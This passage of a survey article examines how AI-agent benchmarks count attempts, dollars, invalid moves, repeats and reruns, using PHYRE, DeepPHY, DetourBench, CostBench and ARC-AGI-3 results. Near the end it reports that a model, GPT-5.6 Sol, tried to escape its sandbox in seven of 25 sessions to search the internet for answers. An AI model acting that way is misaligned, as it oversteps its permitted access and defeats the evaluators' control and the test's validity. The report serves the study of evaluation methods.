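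One of the published logs shows how much a count of queries can understate wasted computation. A model had to choose the resolution for a simulation of flowing liquid. Its first query, at a resolution of 20, used 2.7 million units of computation and was accurate enough, but the model kept doubling the resolution. Its sixth query, at 640, used about 35 billion units, some 13,000 times as much as the first, and the simulation broke down. In total, the model made six times as many queries as it needed and used about 15,000 times as much computation.

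Cao and colleagues tested five models in two settings. In the single-round setting (2,643 tasks), the model gets one guess. In the multi-round setting (2,304 tasks), it can run the simulator up to ten times and receives the error and accumulated cost after each run.

The baseline for the multi-round results is a plain scan, which starts with a coarse setting and refines it by a fixed ratio, such as doubling the number of cells, until two successive results agree. The last two columns give each model's simulation cost as a multiple of the scan's.

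| Model | Success with one guess | Success with up to ten runs | Cost relative to scan, solved tasks only | Cost relative to scan, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 2.3 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 2.7 | 2.08 |

Further runs helped every model, especially on the tasks that demanded high accuracy, where average success rose from 39% with one guess to 71% with up to ten runs. But on the tasks they solved, the models spent 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as a scan that uses no knowledge of physics. Cao and colleagues recommend that models call a scanning program instead of searching themselves.

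These models are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison also favours the scan, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference search had solved. If failures count, GPT-5 falls behind Qwen3-32B on cost, and two models come out slightly cheaper than the scan. But a low figure in the last column isn't necessarily good, because a model that ran one coarse simulation and gave up would also have one.

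Averages can mislead here too. Cao and colleagues report that the language models were about twice as efficient as Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose each new setting. At the lowest accuracy level, the average efficiency (the scan's cost divided by the method's cost) was 2.13 for the language models and 1.05 for Bayesian optimization. Most of that gap comes from one heat simulator, where the efficiencies were 16.81 and 6.13. Without it, the averages are 0.66 and 0.55, a much smaller advantage.

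Even this benchmark's efficiency score covers only simulation, so the model can write any number of tokens without lowering it. The score also excludes the finer simulation that checks each result. In one log of a heat simulation, the agent's query used 53,724 units and the check used 706,482, about 13 times as many.

### Dollars and model calls in programming contests

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, plotted the number of solved problems against both dollars and model calls. They used 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces and allowed up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem. They compared three ways of spending this budget:

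- *Independent attempts.* Each call asks the model for a complete program, with no memory of earlier ones.
- *Feedback-driven revision.* An agent called SWE-agent writes, runs and debugs its program in one long session.
- *Split sessions.* Three separate SWE-agent sessions each get a third of the money.

Independent attempts won on both axes, for every model and at every level of difficulty.

Part of the agent's disadvantage in dollars comes from the model having to reprocess the growing record of the session at every call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls process 55,000 tokens in total and twenty calls process 210,000. Vendors charge less for text the model has already processed. Dong and Shigida used this discount, but on a problem they studied closely, the agent's cost still grew roughly with the square of the number of calls.

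That can't explain why the agent also lost on model calls, where a long call counts the same as a short one. Dong and Shigida had a language model review the failed sessions. It found agents that stuck with slow algorithms, kept making small changes to the same wrong idea, or spent their effort debugging side issues.

However, the same number of model calls can lead to very different numbers of submissions. Fifty independent calls can produce 50 programs for the official judge to check, while an agent may use 50 calls to prepare one. Independent attempts therefore get far more help from the judge, much as o1-ioi did when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. If the horizontal axis showed submissions, the agent might well perform better.

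Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods when the budget is fixed. If a method succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$ dollars per try, the best one to repeat has the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

The logarithm appears because each independent try multiplies the chance that all tries fail by $1-p$. Suppose a single call costs $0.02 and works 30% of the time, while an agent session costs $0.20 and works 80% of the time. The rule gives about 17.8 for the call and 8.0 for the agent. Ten calls cost the same as one agent session, and the probability that at least one call works is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

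The rule applies to a single problem with a known success rate, and a benchmark average can't be used as that rate. The 30% might mean that the model solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. Ten calls per problem would then solve about 50% of them rather than 97%, and the agent would be the better choice if it still solved 80%. The rule also assumes that the user can recognise a correct program.

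Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they don't extend their conclusion to software engineering, where an agent has to navigate a large set of files and can't finish the task in one call.

### When fewer calls cost more

The plan with the fewest tool calls can cost more than a longer one. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price. Some tools carry out a single step, such as searching for hotels, and cost between 15 and 25 units. Others combine several steps and cost the sum of those steps' prices plus or minus a random amount. The prices change from task to task, and the agent can see them.

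If two steps cost 18 and 20 separately and a tool that combines them costs 41, calling the steps separately is cheaper by 3. Ranking the two plans by number of calls would put the more expensive one first.

Completing a task and completing it cheaply were quite different skills. GPT-4o completed 90% of the five-step tasks but followed the cheapest plan on only 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks (94%, compared with 92% for GPT-5) but followed the cheapest plan less often than GPT-5 (84% of tasks, compared with 96%). On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan just under 75% of the time, and about 35% of the time when prices changed partway through.

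Matching the cheapest plan exactly is a strict test, since a plan that costs one unit too much fails along with a very wasteful one. Matching it also doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5 matched the cheapest plan more often than it completed the task, so on some tasks it must have made all the right calls and still not returned the right answer.

### Multiplying budgets together

With several resources to track, it is tempting to combine them into one score. Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *AgentSLABench*, do this by multiplication. If $B$ stands for a budget and $U$ for the amount an agent used, their score for a run is

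$$\text{success} \times \min\left(1, \frac{B_{\text{time}}}{U_{\text{time}}}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{B_{\text{money}}}{U_{\text{money}}}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{B_{\text{memory}}}{U_{\text{memory}}}\right)$$

where memory means computer memory. An agent that succeeds within every budget scores 1, and one that takes twice the allowed time scores 0.5. The trouble is that very different runs can get the same score. All four runs below succeed:

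| Run | Time used | Money used | Memory used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200% of budget | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Expensive | 100% | 200% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Memory-hungry | 100% | 100% | 200% | 0.5 |
| Slightly over on everything | 126% | 126% | 126% | 0.5 |

An agent that stays within every budget but succeeds only half the time also averages 0.5. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each case, and the score doesn't show which one. Using less of a budget doesn't raise the score either, so an agent that uses 1% of every budget scores the same as one that uses all of it.

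Under the formula, going 100% over on memory is exactly as bad as going 100% over on time. A total in dollars at least weights resources by what they cost someone.

Madiraju and Madiraju's results don't really test the formula, because the score equals the plain success rate in every row they report. They also describe the score as zero for any run that goes over budget, which is not what the formula gives.

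They do publish the use of each resource separately, which is more informative than the combined score, but those figures need checking too. They report that their code-writing agent used 95% of its time budget and describe it as close to the limit. According to their other tables, it took 2.84 of the 300 seconds allowed, or less than 1%.

### Prices change but attempts do not

Researchers who count interactions can reply that an agent's cost in dollars depends on market prices as well as on what the agent does. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, so the same run now costs a fifth as much.

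*AI Agents That Matter* accepts much of this. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know which ideas work, from buyers, who want to know which product to use. They advise researchers to control for computation rather than dollar cost, because prices change and large companies can charge less. They recommend dollar cost for buyers, because proxies such as parameter count can be misleading. In June 2024, for example, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use about the same number of parameters per token.

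Price changes don't affect token counts, but a token from one model isn't equivalent to a token from another. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus was on the accuracy-token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the accuracy-dollar frontier in only one. Running time depends on hardware and on how busy the vendor's servers are. SimulCost's formulas avoid these problems, but only for simulators simple enough for someone to write a formula.

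Experience with the task is also a different resource from computation. Suppose method A solves a task with $3.00 of computation and two attempts, while method B uses only $0.60 of computation but needs 20 attempts. If each attempt costs $0.05, A costs $3.10 and B costs $1.60. If the price of computation then falls by 80%, A costs $0.70 and B costs $1.12. A is now cheaper, although neither method has changed and A still needs a tenth as many attempts as B.

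| Cost of one attempt | Price of thinking | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Original | $3.10 | $1.60 |
| $0.05 | 80% lower | $0.70 | $1.12 |
| $50 | Original | $103.00 | $1,000.60 |
| $50 | 80% lower | $100.60 | $1,000.12 |

If each attempt destroys a $50 part, the price of computation hardly matters. Benchmark designers can't know what attempts and computation cost each reader, but if they report the two separately, readers can apply their own prices. ARC Prize does something similar when it lists the dollar cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs beside a score that counts actions.

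Sometimes additional attempts aren't available at any price. A laboratory with only five samples of a material can pay for more thinking before each test, but it can't use method B, which needs 20 attempts.

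## How invalid, repeated and unfinished attempts are counted

Benchmark designers who set a budget of attempts must also decide how to count attempts that the environment rejects as invalid, attempts that repeat earlier ones, and runs where the agent stops before it succeeds. Benchmarks differ in how they count these cases, which can change which agent scores higher.

### Refused placements in PHYRE and DeepPHY

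PHYRE's simulator rejects a ball that overlaps another object or sticks out of the scene. Bakhtin and colleagues give no reward for a rejected placement and don't count it against the attempt budget. This rule fits the agents they tested, most of which work through a ranked list of placements and move on to the next when one doesn't fit in the scene.

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on PHYRE's one-ball puzzles. Such models are bad at writing exact coordinates, so *DeepPHY* lays a 5 by 5 grid over the scene. The model picks one of the 25 cells and one of five ball sizes, which makes 125 possible choices. It gets ten attempts at each of 1,000 puzzles.

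After a failure, the model receives a numbered list of its earlier attempts. A placement that ran but didn't work appears with a picture of what happened. An invalid placement also has its own number, with a note that it was out of bounds or overlapping. The numbering suggests that invalid placements count toward the ten attempts, although the prompt isn't conclusive.

The published PHYRE tables do not separate invalid placements from valid ones that failed, so it is hard to tell how much this rule lowered each model's score. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models, had solved 18.8% of the puzzles after seven attempts and 23.1% after ten, so wasting three of the ten attempts would lower a similar model's score by about four percentage points.

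### Charging for every access

In *DetourBench* (2026), an agent looks through linked records to reach a decision, such as which plan will get a shipment out before a deadline. Opening one record may reveal others. The benchmark explicitly counts each access that reaches the environment as one step, even requests for something that isn't available yet and repeats that change nothing.

A reply in which the model requests no access does not count against the budget. An agent could send such replies forever, so the designers also end a run after 60 replies. The longest run took 24. PHYRE's rule also allows endless runs in principle, since an agent that proposed only invalid placements would never use up its budget.

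The designers know every record and link, so they can use a computer search to find the fewest accesses needed to solve each task. They set the budget at one and a half times this minimum, rounded up. Five models each attempted 25 tasks three times. Of these 375 runs, 99 failed, and 95 of those had used up the budget.

Invalid and duplicate accesses made up 7.6% of the steps counted against the budget in those 95 runs. That is one or two steps on a task with a minimum of 12 steps and so a budget of 18. The runs ended a median of three steps from the goal, so most would probably still have failed if these accesses had not counted. Some might have reached the goal, since 47 ended within two steps of it.

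### Penalty time in programming contests

Programming contests can penalize failed attempts without limiting their number. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by total time. Each solved problem adds the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission. A team that solves a problem after 30 minutes on its third submission therefore adds 70 minutes to its total, while a team that solves it after an hour on its first submission adds 60. Unsolved problems add no time, regardless of how many submissions the team made.

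The contest site Codeforces deducts points for wrong submissions in its regular rounds, but not for programs that fail to compile or fail the first test. This is close to PHYRE's rule, because submissions that were broken from the start are not penalized.

AI developers have used these penalties to compare their systems with human contestants. When DeepMind tested its program-writing system AlphaCode on ten past Codeforces contests in 2022, it simulated submission times and penalties for wrong submissions to estimate where AlphaCode would have ranked. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from that year's ICPC World Finals, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Under the contest's rules, the eight rejected submissions would add 160 minutes of penalty time but would not change the ranking, because the best human team solved 11 problems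 and penalty time only breaks ties.

| | Invalid attempt | Repeated attempt | Task never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Free | Uses an attempt | Lowers the success curve |
| DeepPHY | Apparently uses an attempt | Forbidden by the prompt | Left out of the average number of attempts |
| DetourBench | Uses a step | Uses a step | Counts as a failure, with the remaining distance reported where there is one |
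| ICPC | 20 minutes, if the team later solves the problem | The same | No penalty time |

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents each have a budget of ten attempts and neither learns from failure. Half of agent A's proposals are invalid, but 10% of the valid ones succeed. Agent B's proposals are all valid, and 8% of them succeed.

If invalid proposals don't count toward the budget, A gets ten valid attempts and solves $1 - 0.9^{10}$ of the tasks. If they do count, each of its ten attempts has a 5% chance of success, and A solves $1 - 0.95^{10}$. B solves $1 - 0.92^{10}$ either way.

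| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proposals are free | 65.1% | 56.6% |
| Invalid proposals use up an attempt | 40.1% | 56.6% |

A bigger budget wouldn't change the order of A and B under either rule. A's chance of success per counted attempt is 10% if invalid proposals don't count against the budget and 5% if they do, compared with 8% for B. When invalid proposals count, A ranks higher only if more than 80% of its proposals are valid.

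Counting invalid proposals as attempts lowers an agent's score much less if the agent learns the rules quickly. If A's first two proposals were invalid and the rest were valid, it would have eight valid attempts and solve 57.0% of the tasks, about the same as B.

### Free rejections as probes

The argument for counting rejected attempts is that a rejection gives the agent information. Suppose an agent is booking a room through an online form that refuses any date that is full. If refusals aren't counted, the agent can try dates until the form accepts one, and its record will show a single attempt. Another agent that found the available date by reading the hotel's calendar would get the same score.

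An agent could use PHYRE's rule in a similar way to find the exact edge of an object. It would propose a ball well inside the object and move it outwards a little at a time. Rejected placements would not count as attempts, so the agent would use only one attempt to find the edge, on the first placement that the simulator accepted. This trick helps little in PHYRE, where the agent already has a picture of the scene. It would help far more in an environment with hidden rules, such as ARC-AGI-3, where finding out which actions do anything is part of the test.

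There is also a practical reason to count refused commands, which still take time and may cause trouble on a real machine or website. Someone choosing between A and B for everyday use might reasonably care that half of A's commands fail before they start.

The argument against counting invalid attempts is that the score then reflects two abilities at once. Xu and colleagues added grids and labels to their environments to test physical reasoning rather than the ability to locate objects in a picture. But a model might predict exactly how the balls will roll and still misjudge whether a large ball fits into a given cell. If invalid placements use up attempts, that model loses points for the kind of weakness the designers were trying to exclude.

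The model may not be at fault when an attempt fails. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues warn that quirks of a benchmark can raise or lower scores and so misrepresent what an agent can do, and that limitations of the software around a model can make its score a poor guide to its real-world usefulness. They want evaluators to analyse the logs of each run systematically instead of relying on the final result. If a form rejected a correct answer because of a missing comma, for example, the log would show this but the success rate would not.

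How heavily a rejected proposal should count against an agent depends on whether following the environment's rules is part of the skill being tested. It clearly is for an agent that will operate machinery, but it mostly isn't in a test of intuitive physics. Evaluators don't have to choose in advance if they let each run continue until the agent has made ten valid attempts, set a generous limit on rejections, and record every proposal. As long as the agent isn't told how many attempts it has left, they can later calculate the score with rejections counted by ignoring everything after the tenth proposal. They couldn't calculate both scores if they stopped each run at ten proposals, because a run with rejections would end before the agent had made ten valid attempts.

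The choice also matters less when one attempt contains many actions. In VRL-Bench, for instance, an invalid action can waste a step without wasting the whole attempt.

### Repeats

PHYRE's simulator always gives the same result for the same placement, so an agent that repeats a failed placement will fail again. The repeat is still a valid query and counts towards the budget. DeepPHY's prompt tells the model not to repeat any earlier combination of cell and size.

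Repeating an attempt is more reasonable where outcomes vary. If a robot's grip works 60% of the time, trying the same grip again after a failure is a good plan, and the second try takes as long as the first. But where an evaluation is slow and always gives the same answer, an experimenter can look up the earlier result. For this reason, one benchmark for designing molecules does not count repeat evaluations of the same molecule.

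Agents can also repeat whole runs. In DeepPHY, Xu and colleagues report Pass@K, the share of tasks solved within K attempts. The scores only make sense if each attempt is a complete run of up to ten placements. For o3, Pass@1 is 22.5%, which is close to its success rate after ten placements and far above the 2.9% it achieved with its first placement.

Read this way, Pass@5 allows up to 50 placements per puzzle, and the extra runs help some agents much more than others. An agent that chose at random went from 7.8% with one run to 22.7% with five. Alibaba's smallest Qwen model stayed at 8.2% throughout, as one would expect if it kept making the same choices. Xu and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. A model that repeats itself gains almost nothing from the four extra runs, although the benchmark counts them all. The number of models that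 beat the random agent fell from 13 of 16 with one run to three with five.

### Averages over solved puzzles

On DeepPHY's version of PHYRE, none of the models solved more than 4% of the puzzles with its first placement. Success rose slowly with further attempts, and the best result after ten was o3's 23.1%. Xu and colleagues take the slow rise as a sign that the models had trouble learning from their failures.

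Xu and colleagues also report the average number of attempts, but only over the puzzles each model solved. The last column of this table instead gives the censored average, calculated from their success curves with each unsolved puzzle counted as 11 attempts.

| Agent | Solved within 10 attempts | Average attempts, solved puzzles only | Censored average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 23.1% | 4.58 | 9.52 |
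| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4% | 5.02 | 10.02 |
| Random placement | 7.6% | 5.00 | 10.54 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 2.5% | 3.25 | 10.81 |

Claude 4.0 Sonnet solved only about one puzzle in forty. It appears fastest in the third column but ranks behind random placement on the censored average. The censored averages are all close to 11 because every agent failed most of the puzzles, so they are a weak measure of speed.

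DetourBench also measures efficiency on successful runs only. It divides the smallest possible number of accesses by the number the agent used, so perfect play scores 1. The model GLM-5.2 came third of five for efficiency with 0.836, although it had the lowest success rate, 58.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded slightly more often (61.3%) but scored 0.803.

GLM might have looked efficient only because it solved easier tasks, so the designers compared the models on the 13 tasks that all five had solved at least once. GLM still ranked third. This comparison is fairer than a plain average over solved tasks, but it leaves out the hardest tasks and counts only successful runs.

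Invalid and repeated steps account for little of the difference in efficiency. On one task that required at least 15 accesses, all five models succeeded every time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 accesses and GLM 21.7, but neither made any invalid or duplicate accesses. GLM's extra steps were all valid requests for records it did not need. Counting only errors and repeats would have given the two models the same score.

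### The perfect billiards score

DeepPHY has five environments besides PHYRE, including a billiards simulation. The model has up to 15 shots to pot the nine-ball. For each shot, it chooses one of three speeds and one of nine places to strike the cue ball. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time, compared with 75% for the next-best model and 48% for random shots. It averaged 7.5 shots, fewer than the human player's 12.3.

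Xu and colleagues call this result misleading. The models consistently hit the ball as hard as possible along the most direct line to a pocket and rarely used spin to control where the cue ball stopped. GPT-4o-mini's output was deterministic and the environment had no randomness, so the model could keep repeating a crude solution that happened to work. A hundred successes of this kind are closer to one success counted a hundred times. GPT-4o-mini also solved under 10% of the PHYRE puzzles, which supports this reading.

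In the AAAI 2026 version of *DeepPHY*, the best billiards score in the opening figure is 72.5%, although the text still discusses GPT-4o-mini's score of 100%.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

The models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, and later work has produced higher scores. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used a finer grid of 8 by 8 cells and eight ball sizes. With ten attempts, o3 solved 30.8% of the PHYRE puzzles, and a small Qwen model rose from 5.9% to 34.5% after training on PHYRE and a related set of puzzles. But random placement also scored higher than in the original study (10.8% instead of 7.6%), so part of o3's apparent improvement probably comes from the changed set-up.

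*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) tested newer Qwen models with an 8 by 8 grid and three ball sizes. From images alone, the best model solved about 13% of the PHYRE puzzles in ten attempts. When the researchers replaced the images of earlier attempts with short descriptions of events, such as one object bouncing off another, success rose to about 23%. They also cut the billiards budget from 15 shots to ten, because scores in early tests were approaching 100% and would no longer have distinguished the models.

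The highest scores come from Interphyre, a harder set of puzzles built on PHYRE. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let models inspect a scene, run simulations and test changes within a limited number of turns. When models had to answer without experimenting, they solved almost none of the puzzles on the two hardest levels. With experiments and written lessons from earlier practice puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of one level and 76% of the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96%, respectively.

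Interphyre's figures are not comparable with DeepPHY's 23.1% because a turn in Interphyre may be a simulation or just a look at the scene, while an attempt in DeepPHY is always a proposed solution. Interphyre's figures still show that current models can solve difficult physics puzzles if they are allowed to experiment.

### How far a failed run had to go

The censored average treats all failures alike, whether the agent was one step from the goal or had made no progress at all. DetourBench distinguishes them by calculating how many more accesses the agent would have needed with perfect play from the point where it stopped. If $L$ is the smallest number of accesses that solves the task, $C$ the number the agent used and $R$ the number still needed, then

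$$\text{progress} = 1 - \frac{R}{L}, \qquad \text{detour} = \frac{C + R - L}{L}$$

In the shipping task, $L$ is 20 and the budget is 30. Six runs failed. In two, the agent gave up when one more access would have finished the task. In three, it used up the budget with one or three accesses still needed. In the sixth, it chose the wrong plan and could not undo the choice, so the remaining distance is undefined.

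In one run, the agent gave up after 25 accesses. Its progress was 0.95 and its detour was $(25 + 1 - 20)/20$, or 0.30. A run that used all 30 accesses and was still three short had progress of 0.85 and a detour of 0.65.

Neither detour nor progress is enough to judge an agent by itself. An agent that quit before its first access would have a detour of zero, the same as one that played perfectly, and only its progress of zero would distinguish the two.

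The method also needs a complete map of the task and a state that carries over from one step to the next. It would be useless for PHYRE, because the scene resets after every failure, so the agent is always one placement away from success.

### Runs that crash

Sometimes a run ends because the software fails. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and the other ten runs crash. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 66.7% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the evaluator repeats the ten runs, the rate could be anything from 60% to 70%.

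DetourBench's designers reran the episodes that infrastructure faults had cut short. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, evaluators using Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can instead have it score whatever state the agent had reached before the error. If they have also asked for retries, Inspect scores only the last retry. The crashes still count towards a limit that evaluators can set, such as 10% of the runs, and Inspect marks the whole evaluation as an error if they exceed it.

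Rerunning a crashed attempt is fair when the evaluator's computer caused the crash. If the agent caused it, for instance by filling the machine's memory, a rerun gives the agent an extra attempt that other agents don't get.

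## What the count leaves out: rich feedback, practice and prior knowledge

An agent may learn far more from an attempt in one benchmark than in another, even if both count attempts the same way. The count also excludes any practice the agent had before the test and anything it already knew about similar tasks.

### Five hundred guesses or ten

Suppose a machine has 1,000 numbered settings and only one of them works. If an agent learns only that a try failed, it has to test the settings one by one, which takes about 500 tries on average. If it also learns whether each wrong setting was too high or too low, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each try. The first try leaves at most 500 settings, the second at most 250, and the ninth at most one, so the agent needs no more than ten tries.

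Even an agent that guesses at random among the settings it hasn't ruled out benefits from the hints. It needs about 12 tries on average, roughly a fortieth of what the best possible agent needs without them. With a budget of ten tries, the best agent without hints would solve only 1% of such puzzles. Someone who saw only the two agents' scores might think the random guesser was the better learner.

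Language models benefit from feedback too. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam helped models far more when they were told whether each answer was right.

### What PHYRE agents see after a failure

PHYRE's feedback can be much richer than "too high" or "too low". The images an agent can look at after an attempt might show, for example, that the ball rolled in the right direction but stopped short. Bakhtin and colleagues call this "privileged information" because it supplements the success or failure signal. To use it, an agent has to work out what would have happened if it had placed the ball slightly differently. None of their five agents did this, so they learned no more from a near miss than from a hopeless attempt.

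Every PHYRE agent can see these images, so it is fair for an agent that ignores them to score lower. But ten attempts in PHYRE are not the same as ten attempts in a benchmark that reports only that an attempt failed. The form of the feedback matters even within PHYRE, where Memery and Subr's best model solved more puzzles in ten attempts when short descriptions of events replaced the images.

### Practice before and during the test

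PHYRE's count also leaves out practice on the training tasks. The DQN trained on 100,000 placements for each task, or about 200 million in the cross-template test, which has 20 training templates of 100 tasks each. The test allows up to 100 attempts on each of 500 tasks, or 50,000 attempts at most. The DQN therefore trained on at least 4,000 placements for every attempt counted.

Leaving practice uncounted makes sense if the aim is to measure how well an agent applies general knowledge of physics to new puzzles. But PHYRE sets no limit on practice, so a team that runs ten times as much simulation may get a higher AUCCESS without a better learning method.

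Attempts at one test task can also serve as practice for the next. By the time DQN-O starts its 101st task, it may have learned from as many as 10,000 attempts at earlier ones. PHYRE gives the agent every test task at once and lets it choose the order. An agent could spend all 100 attempts on one task purely to explore. Failing that task would lower its AUCCESS by at most 0.2 points, since the task is one of 500, and what the agent learned might help with the other 99 tasks from the same template.

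This would be a sensible way to learn, and Bakhtin and colleagues similarly recommend starting with simple tasks. But to measure total experience, an evaluator would have to plot success against all the agent's attempts since the test began, rather than restarting the count for each task.

### Simulators inside the agent

An agent with its own copy of the environment can practise during the test without using any attempts. Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged doing this with simulators that have hand-coded rules for PHYRE's physics or, in the extreme case, with PHYRE's own simulator. They also objected to learned models with a lot of hand-coded knowledge built in. But in the same paper they recommended that agents learn to predict what the simulator will do, although they expected that a neural network would struggle to copy it exactly.

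*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness released in July 2026 in which the model writes its own simulator of each ARC-AGI-3 game. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, tests the program against the moves it has already made, and uses it to plan. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) explains that Schema cancels the rest of the planned moves if the game does something the program didn't predict.

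Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored only 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's memory settings.

Planning inside a simulator can save many moves. If a game has five keys and a level takes 12 key presses, there are about 244 million possible sequences. A program can search them in the simulator without making any moves that count.

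Whether searching in a simulator is learning or a way around the action count depends mostly on where the simulator's rules came from. A hand-coded copy of PHYRE's physics contains rules that the agent never had to discover, and one copy works for every puzzle. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules, so an agent has to work them out from moves that count towards its score. A measure of sample efficiency should reward getting more out of each observation, and Allen and colleagues argue that people run simulations in their heads too. The search uses computation that the action count leaves out, but an evaluator can report that separately.

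The agent also has to work out its goal, and a simulator that reproduces every move so far may still have the wrong condition for winning. Lehmann and colleagues tested several ways of combining play with simulator-writing on the 25 public games, using Opus 4.8. The best score, 88.5%, came from letting the playing agent decide when to ask a second agent for a simulator. Repairing simulators automatically after each wrong prediction made them much more accurate, but the score was only 83.1%.

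Comparisons with people are more doubtful. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a result achieved with these tools reflects the model and its tools together. People might also need fewer moves if they could write a program to search for the solution.

### Playing without a simulator

High scores on the public games don't require a written simulator. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% for AVO, an agent system it had previously used to speed up software for graphics processors. NVIDIA wanted to test a general-purpose agent without a component made for ARC-AGI-3, so it chose not to build the system around written simulators. Claude Opus 5 received each frame as a grid of text and played the game directly. AVO added a memory that lasted through long runs and a supervisor that could suggest a new approach if the agent got stuck.

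AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. Tycho, which Lehmann and colleagues built, needed 6,641 with the same model and the option of writing a simulator. This shows that direct play can take just as few actions, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much a simulator helps.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran a more controlled comparison. One version of his agent had to describe each game in words, while others had to maintain a working simulator. The most demanding version also had to simplify its simulator and check it against everything it had observed. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, both the version that used words and the most demanding version completed every public level. The first used 41% fewer actions than the human reference and the second used less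 than half as many as the reference. So the extra requirements may have saved some actions, but Sol could solve the games without them. (The version that used words could still run short programs, so this wasn't a comparison between coding and no coding.)

Lehmann and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiment with newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.68%, even without a simulator. Simulators still reduced the number of actions, but for the Claude models only when the system repaired the simulators automatically.

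A rule against simulators would also be hard to enforce, because models sometimes write them without being asked. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, but no instructions to build anything. Opus wrote 269 programs, including search functions for 23 of the 25 public games and working simulators for nine, and scored 96.2%.

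Berman also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up. In seven of the 25 sessions, it tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment where its programs ran, to look for answers on the internet. The sandbox had no internet connection. If Sol had succeeded, its moves would have reflected information it had not learned by playing, which would have been a much clearer case of evasion than writing a simulator.

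### Public games and second runs

Schema's and AVO's results come from the public games, where an agent can get a perfect score without learning anything. ARC Prize has published 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing these games. It has also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The paper states that scores on these games are not a valid measure of progress towards general intelligence.

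There is no sign that Schema or AVO copied recorded solutions. But if a developer watches an agent fail on the public games and adjusts the harness until it succeeds, some of the learning happens between runs. The model may also have seen the games in training. Rodionov points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, and concludes only that agents have exhausted the public set.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games makes it less likely that the public scores were mostly memorisation, since current models can evidently do as well on games they haven't seen. But it doesn't show how Schema or AVO would have done on those games with the models they used. NVIDIA says that AVO raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is from the harder semi-private set. In the same announcement, NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution.

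Schema's scores also include second runs. If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. This can raise the average even if nothing improves between runs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on any game. It averages 80 with one run per game, but 90 if it gets a second run whenever it scores 60 and keeps the better score.

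Keeping only the better run also leaves the other run's actions out of the count. Suppose the human reference for a level is 30 actions, and an agent uses 90 in its first run and 30 in its second. The agent scores 100% for the level on its second run alone. If both runs counted, it would have used 120 actions and scored about 6%.

Reruns have raised other systems' scores too. PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model search a complete log of its play, rose from 94.6% to 97.4% when its developers reran some of the games. Berman's Opus 5 agent rose from 96.2% to 99.3% with two tries per game. Tycho scored 100% with a single run per game, so its result is better than a comparison with Schema's 98.98% suggests.

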